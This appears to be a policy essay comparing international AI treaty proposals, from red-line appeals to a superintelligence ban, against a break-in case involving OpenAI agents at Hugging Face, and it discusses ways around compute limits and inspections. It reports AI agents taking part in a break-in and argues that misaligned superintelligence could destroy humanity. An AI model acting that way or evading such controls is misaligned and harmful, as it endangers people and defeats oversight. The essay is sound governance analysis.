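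The superintelligence agreement has many reporting duties. Governments must update their lists of large chip clusters at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before chips are moved, and report any training run they discover above the limits. None of these duties describes a break-in. The draft protects employees who report violations or "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction", so an OpenAI engineer who told the technical body about the Hugging Face attack would be protected only if the attack counted as one or the other.

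Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that the safety protocol should oblige states to block unacceptably dangerous systems, enforce common standards and cooperate with verification. Negotiators could add incident reporting to the standards or make it a condition of a licence.

If a framework or hybrid treaty did contain a reporting duty, one government's failure to report would not automatically excuse another's. Villalobos and Maas class framework conventions as law-making treaties, whose duties apply to each member regardless of what the others do. Washington would have to report the Hugging Face attack even if Beijing had hidden a similar one a month earlier. This is stricter than the step-by-step exchange Schelling recommended, in which each side can stop when the other does, and it could be harder to sustain between rivals.

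### Who would decide what to do?

The conditional treaty gives the decision to the AI safety institutes, which must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. A doubtful case should therefore lead to a pause. After the break-in, OpenAI would have had to explain why its agents were still safe to develop. But no test can prove this, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An institute that took the requirement literally might never approve anything.

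An American institute would probably examine OpenAI's model, because institutes may be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. Other institutes would have to trust its results. If the American institute found the risk acceptable and Chinese experts disagreed, the treaty would provide no way to settle the dispute. The American government would also be responsible for enforcing any pause.

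The superintelligence agreement has a faster procedure. China could raise a concern about the break-in, and the United States would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. China could then ask the Executive Council for an inspection of OpenAI. But the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States could block it.

In an emergency, the technical body can act on its own authority. It can pause a training run if a model shows worrying behaviour, and its director can change the training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Neither power fits the Hugging Face case well, because the immediate problem was a model that already existed and was running.

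Under the draft, a member may act without waiting for the council if someone starts to build superintelligence. It may sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, destroy a data centre. The break-in alone would not justify this, but anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. If investigators found that OpenAI had trained the agents' model illegally, China could claim a right to attack the company's data centres. Members promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as provocation, but an American president would be unlikely to keep that promise after a Chinese missile strike on Texas.

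The table shows how each proposal would apply to the break-in. "No answer" means that the proposal leaves the question open.

| Proposal | Prohibited? | Reportable? | Who decides? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Scientists' five red lines | Yes, if the agents were able to cause serious losses | No answer | No answer | No answer |
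| Framework convention alone | No specific rule | No specific rule | The conference of the parties could discuss it | Perhaps talks on a protocol |
| Framework convention with safety protocol | Only if it showed that the system's risk was unacceptable | Only if standards or licences required it | Bodies that the protocol creates | A stricter tier or a ban |
| Hybrid treaty | Depends on the detailed articles | Depends on the detailed articles | Depends on the powers states give its institution | Depends on the detailed articles |
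| Conditional safety treaty | Not in itself | Not under the treaty's provisions | AI safety institutes; no answer if they disagree | The state must pause development if the risk is unacceptable |
| Superintelligence agreement | Not in itself, but training the model might have been | No answer | The United States and China, by consensus | An explanation within five days, then perhaps an inspection or sanctions |

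### Red lines without rules

The Global Call's row has no answers because the term "red line" doesn't specify what is prohibited. One government could support red lines because it wants to ban autonomous weapons, and another because it wants to ban fake videos of its leaders. Both could sincerely endorse the Call and later find that they hadn't agreed on what to ban.

Its supporters can reply that an appeal only has to get governments to start negotiating, and that scientists from rival countries have already agreed on a list. That is reasonable, but the scientists did not represent their governments and would not have to give up any weapons or revenue. There is also no judge to decide whether a case falls under their list. If OpenAI said that its agents could never have caused serious losses, somebody would need the authority to examine the agents and reject that claim.

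The Call does settle that some uses or behaviours should be forbidden whatever their benefits, whereas the four-tier system lets governments weigh benefits against risks when they decide how much risk to tolerate. A government that accepts the idea of red lines therefore gives up a little of that discretion.

### Would a framework take too long?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues think there is a small chance that AI could pose global risks within a few years of their 2024 paper. Even if a framework convention on AI produced its first protocol as quickly as the ozone convention did, the rules could easily come after the systems they were meant to control.

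They reply that states should prepare the convention and the safety protocol quickly, let a core group adopt the protocol first, and improve both over time. To speed up the convention, they also suggest leaving most new institutions to the protocols. That would make the convention easier to sign, but negotiators would then have to use the safety protocol to set up a council, a commission, an agency and a laboratory, and decide who pays for them. This might take up much of the time saved on the convention.

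Some researchers think any treaty would take too long. According to Scholefield and colleagues, these researchers would instead strengthen the organisations that already work on AI and rely for now on voluntary standards and declarations. Governments could agree on a voluntary form for reporting incidents sooner than they could ratify a treaty, but a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing break-in could ignore the form.

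The other binding proposals would not necessarily be faster. The superintelligence agreement gives governments only 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, but that period starts when the agreement takes effect, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will to conclude it does not exist.

### The case for banning superintelligence

Scher and colleagues argue that developers do not know how to give an AI system reliable goals, and that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. They want states to stop well before such a system is possible, because nobody can predict which training run would produce one.

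They support their estimate of the danger partly with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't establish that the true risk is 10 per cent. But their argument doesn't depend on that figure. A 1 per cent risk would still be far higher than regulators accept for a nuclear reactor, and the consequences would be far worse.

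A ban in one country would achieve little. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover every country with enough chips, which is why it includes export controls and, in the end, force.

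The ban could itself start a war, and a government could misuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that continuing the race is worse for freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That answer is persuasive only if someone is likely to build superintelligence soon and manage to control it. A reader who doubts either will see the ban as a definite increase in surveillance to guard against an uncertain threat.

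Others accept the danger but think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do most of the research needed to make their successors safe. The paper argues that early systems might not be able to solve the problem, or might not be trustworthy enough for people to rely on their solutions. It also concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how hard the safety problem is.

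Even the ban, the broadest prohibition, could start from agreed cases. The paper sketches a possible route to it in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other before large training runs. They would accept limits and a full agreement only later. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

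### Banning what nobody can define

The draft defines superintelligence as AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition. If a treaty only banned superintelligence, any company could claim that its newest model didn't meet the definition.

Scher and colleagues avoid most of this problem by setting numerical limits on training compute. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was superintelligent, because the training would be illegal anyway. The definition of superintelligence mainly gives the reason for the limits. This approach works well for training but less well for research, where the draft restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

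Suppose a hospital laboratory develops a way to train a cancer-detecting model on a tenth of the usual data. Research on medical diagnosis is allowed. But if the method also worked for general models, it could greatly reduce the computation they need, and research that does this is restricted. Officials would have to decide whether the permission or the restriction took priority, perhaps before the laboratory knew what else its method could do.

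### Routes around a limit on computation

The draft restricts research because better methods would otherwise soon make a limit on computation ineffective. The paper estimates that 16 H100 chips, the largest group that owners could keep unmonitored, would need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit. If methods improved threefold each year, a rate the paper cites, then after one year the same chips could match a model trained at that limit in eight months, and after three years in less than a month.

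Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold, according to the same research. Approaches unlike today's might need far less still. A research ban could slow this progress, and according to the paper, states could watch the few thousand people who work at the leading companies. The paper also acknowledges that a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which governments would be much less likely to find.

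The Hugging Face attack points to another gap, because a company can make an existing model more capable without training it further, for example by giving it better instructions or other agents to work with. The technical body could test for this and lower the limits on new training in response, but the existing model would remain.

Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because it is easier to check, and in August 2025 they did not think that existing models were obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, a judgement now more than a year old. They also warn that once a model is dangerous just to run, states will have to control its use as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count the chips in a building fairly easily, but to catch a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, they would have to know what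 the agents on those chips were doing.
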